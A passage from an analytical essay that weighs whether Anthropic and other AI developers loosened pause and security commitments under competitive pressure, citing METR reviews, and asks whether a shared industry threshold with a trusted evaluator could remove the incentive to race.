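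The argument about badly placed thresholds holds up well for replication. A freely available Qwen system passed Anthropic's original 50% mark in 2024 and no known disaster followed, so that threshold was probably too low to justify expensive safeguards. The ambiguity also seems real, because researchers at METR, which has no model to sell, were also very uncertain about how to interpret Anthropic's data.

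A badly placed threshold is a reason to move the threshold or improve the test, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic removed the pause that was supposed to follow. The company defends that decision by citing the disadvantage of acting alone. Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic also concedes in its policy that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and careless rivals overtake it, has not yet arisen. It therefore dropped the promise before suffering that disadvantage. The company and its critics largely agree on why it removed the pause, but disagree about whether it should have accepted the disadvantage.

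The timing of some smaller changes also looks suspicious. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, shortly before activating it. It narrowed the research threshold on 8 July 2026, a week before the date by which METR thinks Anthropic's models may have crossed it. There are reasonable arguments for both changes. In the case of the security standard, few employees could steal a model, and a novice who wants help with a weapon is more likely to use a jailbreak than stolen weights. Anthropic wanted the research threshold to detect the start of runaway acceleration rather than steady progress. People also tend to notice flaws in a definition when they are about to apply it, so the timing doesn't prove a motive.

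Other evidence counts against the harshest criticism. Anthropic has opened itself to more outside scrutiny, some of it unwelcome. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic still gave METR extensive access later that year. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company will sometimes give up a product for safety.

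On balance, the record supports the companies' claim that early thresholds were poorly placed, but it favours the critics on the commitments that could have been most burdensome. Both companies added safeguards when they could still release their models with them, but also gave themselves more freedom to continue if a rival was less careful.

### Would a shared line change the incentive?

A pause puts a company at a disadvantage mainly because its rivals keep going. Suppose two companies have models with equal time horizons and one stops for six months. If the other's time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the pace METR reported in November, it would grow by a factor of about 3.2 during the pause. If both stopped, neither would fall behind. A shared line would therefore remove the main reason Anthropic gives for not committing to pause alone.

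Google has a similar reason to want common rules. According to ConductAtlas, the company acknowledges that its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly. A thief who can't steal one company's model may be able to steal a similar model from a company with weaker security.

Conditional promises could help developers reach an agreement. A company that promises to stop if its rivals do risks little if they refuse, and gives them a reason to accept. An unconditional promise gives a rival less reason to cooperate, because the rival benefits whether or not it cooperates.

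AI companies and many campaigners still disagree about what the shared rule should be. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for laws that include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but he considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic has also said it would bring governments and rivals together to determine whether a coordinated slowdown could work. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that sceptics see such warnings as a possible business strategy to attract regulation to the frontier while the company keeps racing towards it.

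A shared line may also fail because developers could gain too much by crossing it first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from Anthropic's securities filing that recursive self-improvement is the company's core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. If every leading developer thinks this way, the gain may be so large that even certain detection would not deter them, as in the earlier calculation.

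Developers would also have to prove to each other that they were keeping to the line, and the best evidence is often what they most want to hide. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment to remove information that could accelerate other developers, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. An agreement could work the same way, with an evaluator who sees everything but publishes only a verdict. The evaluator, rather than the developer, would then decide whether 1.97 was close enough to two. But rivals would have to trust the same evaluator, which would be hard if one of them could redact its reports, as Anthropic could with METR's.
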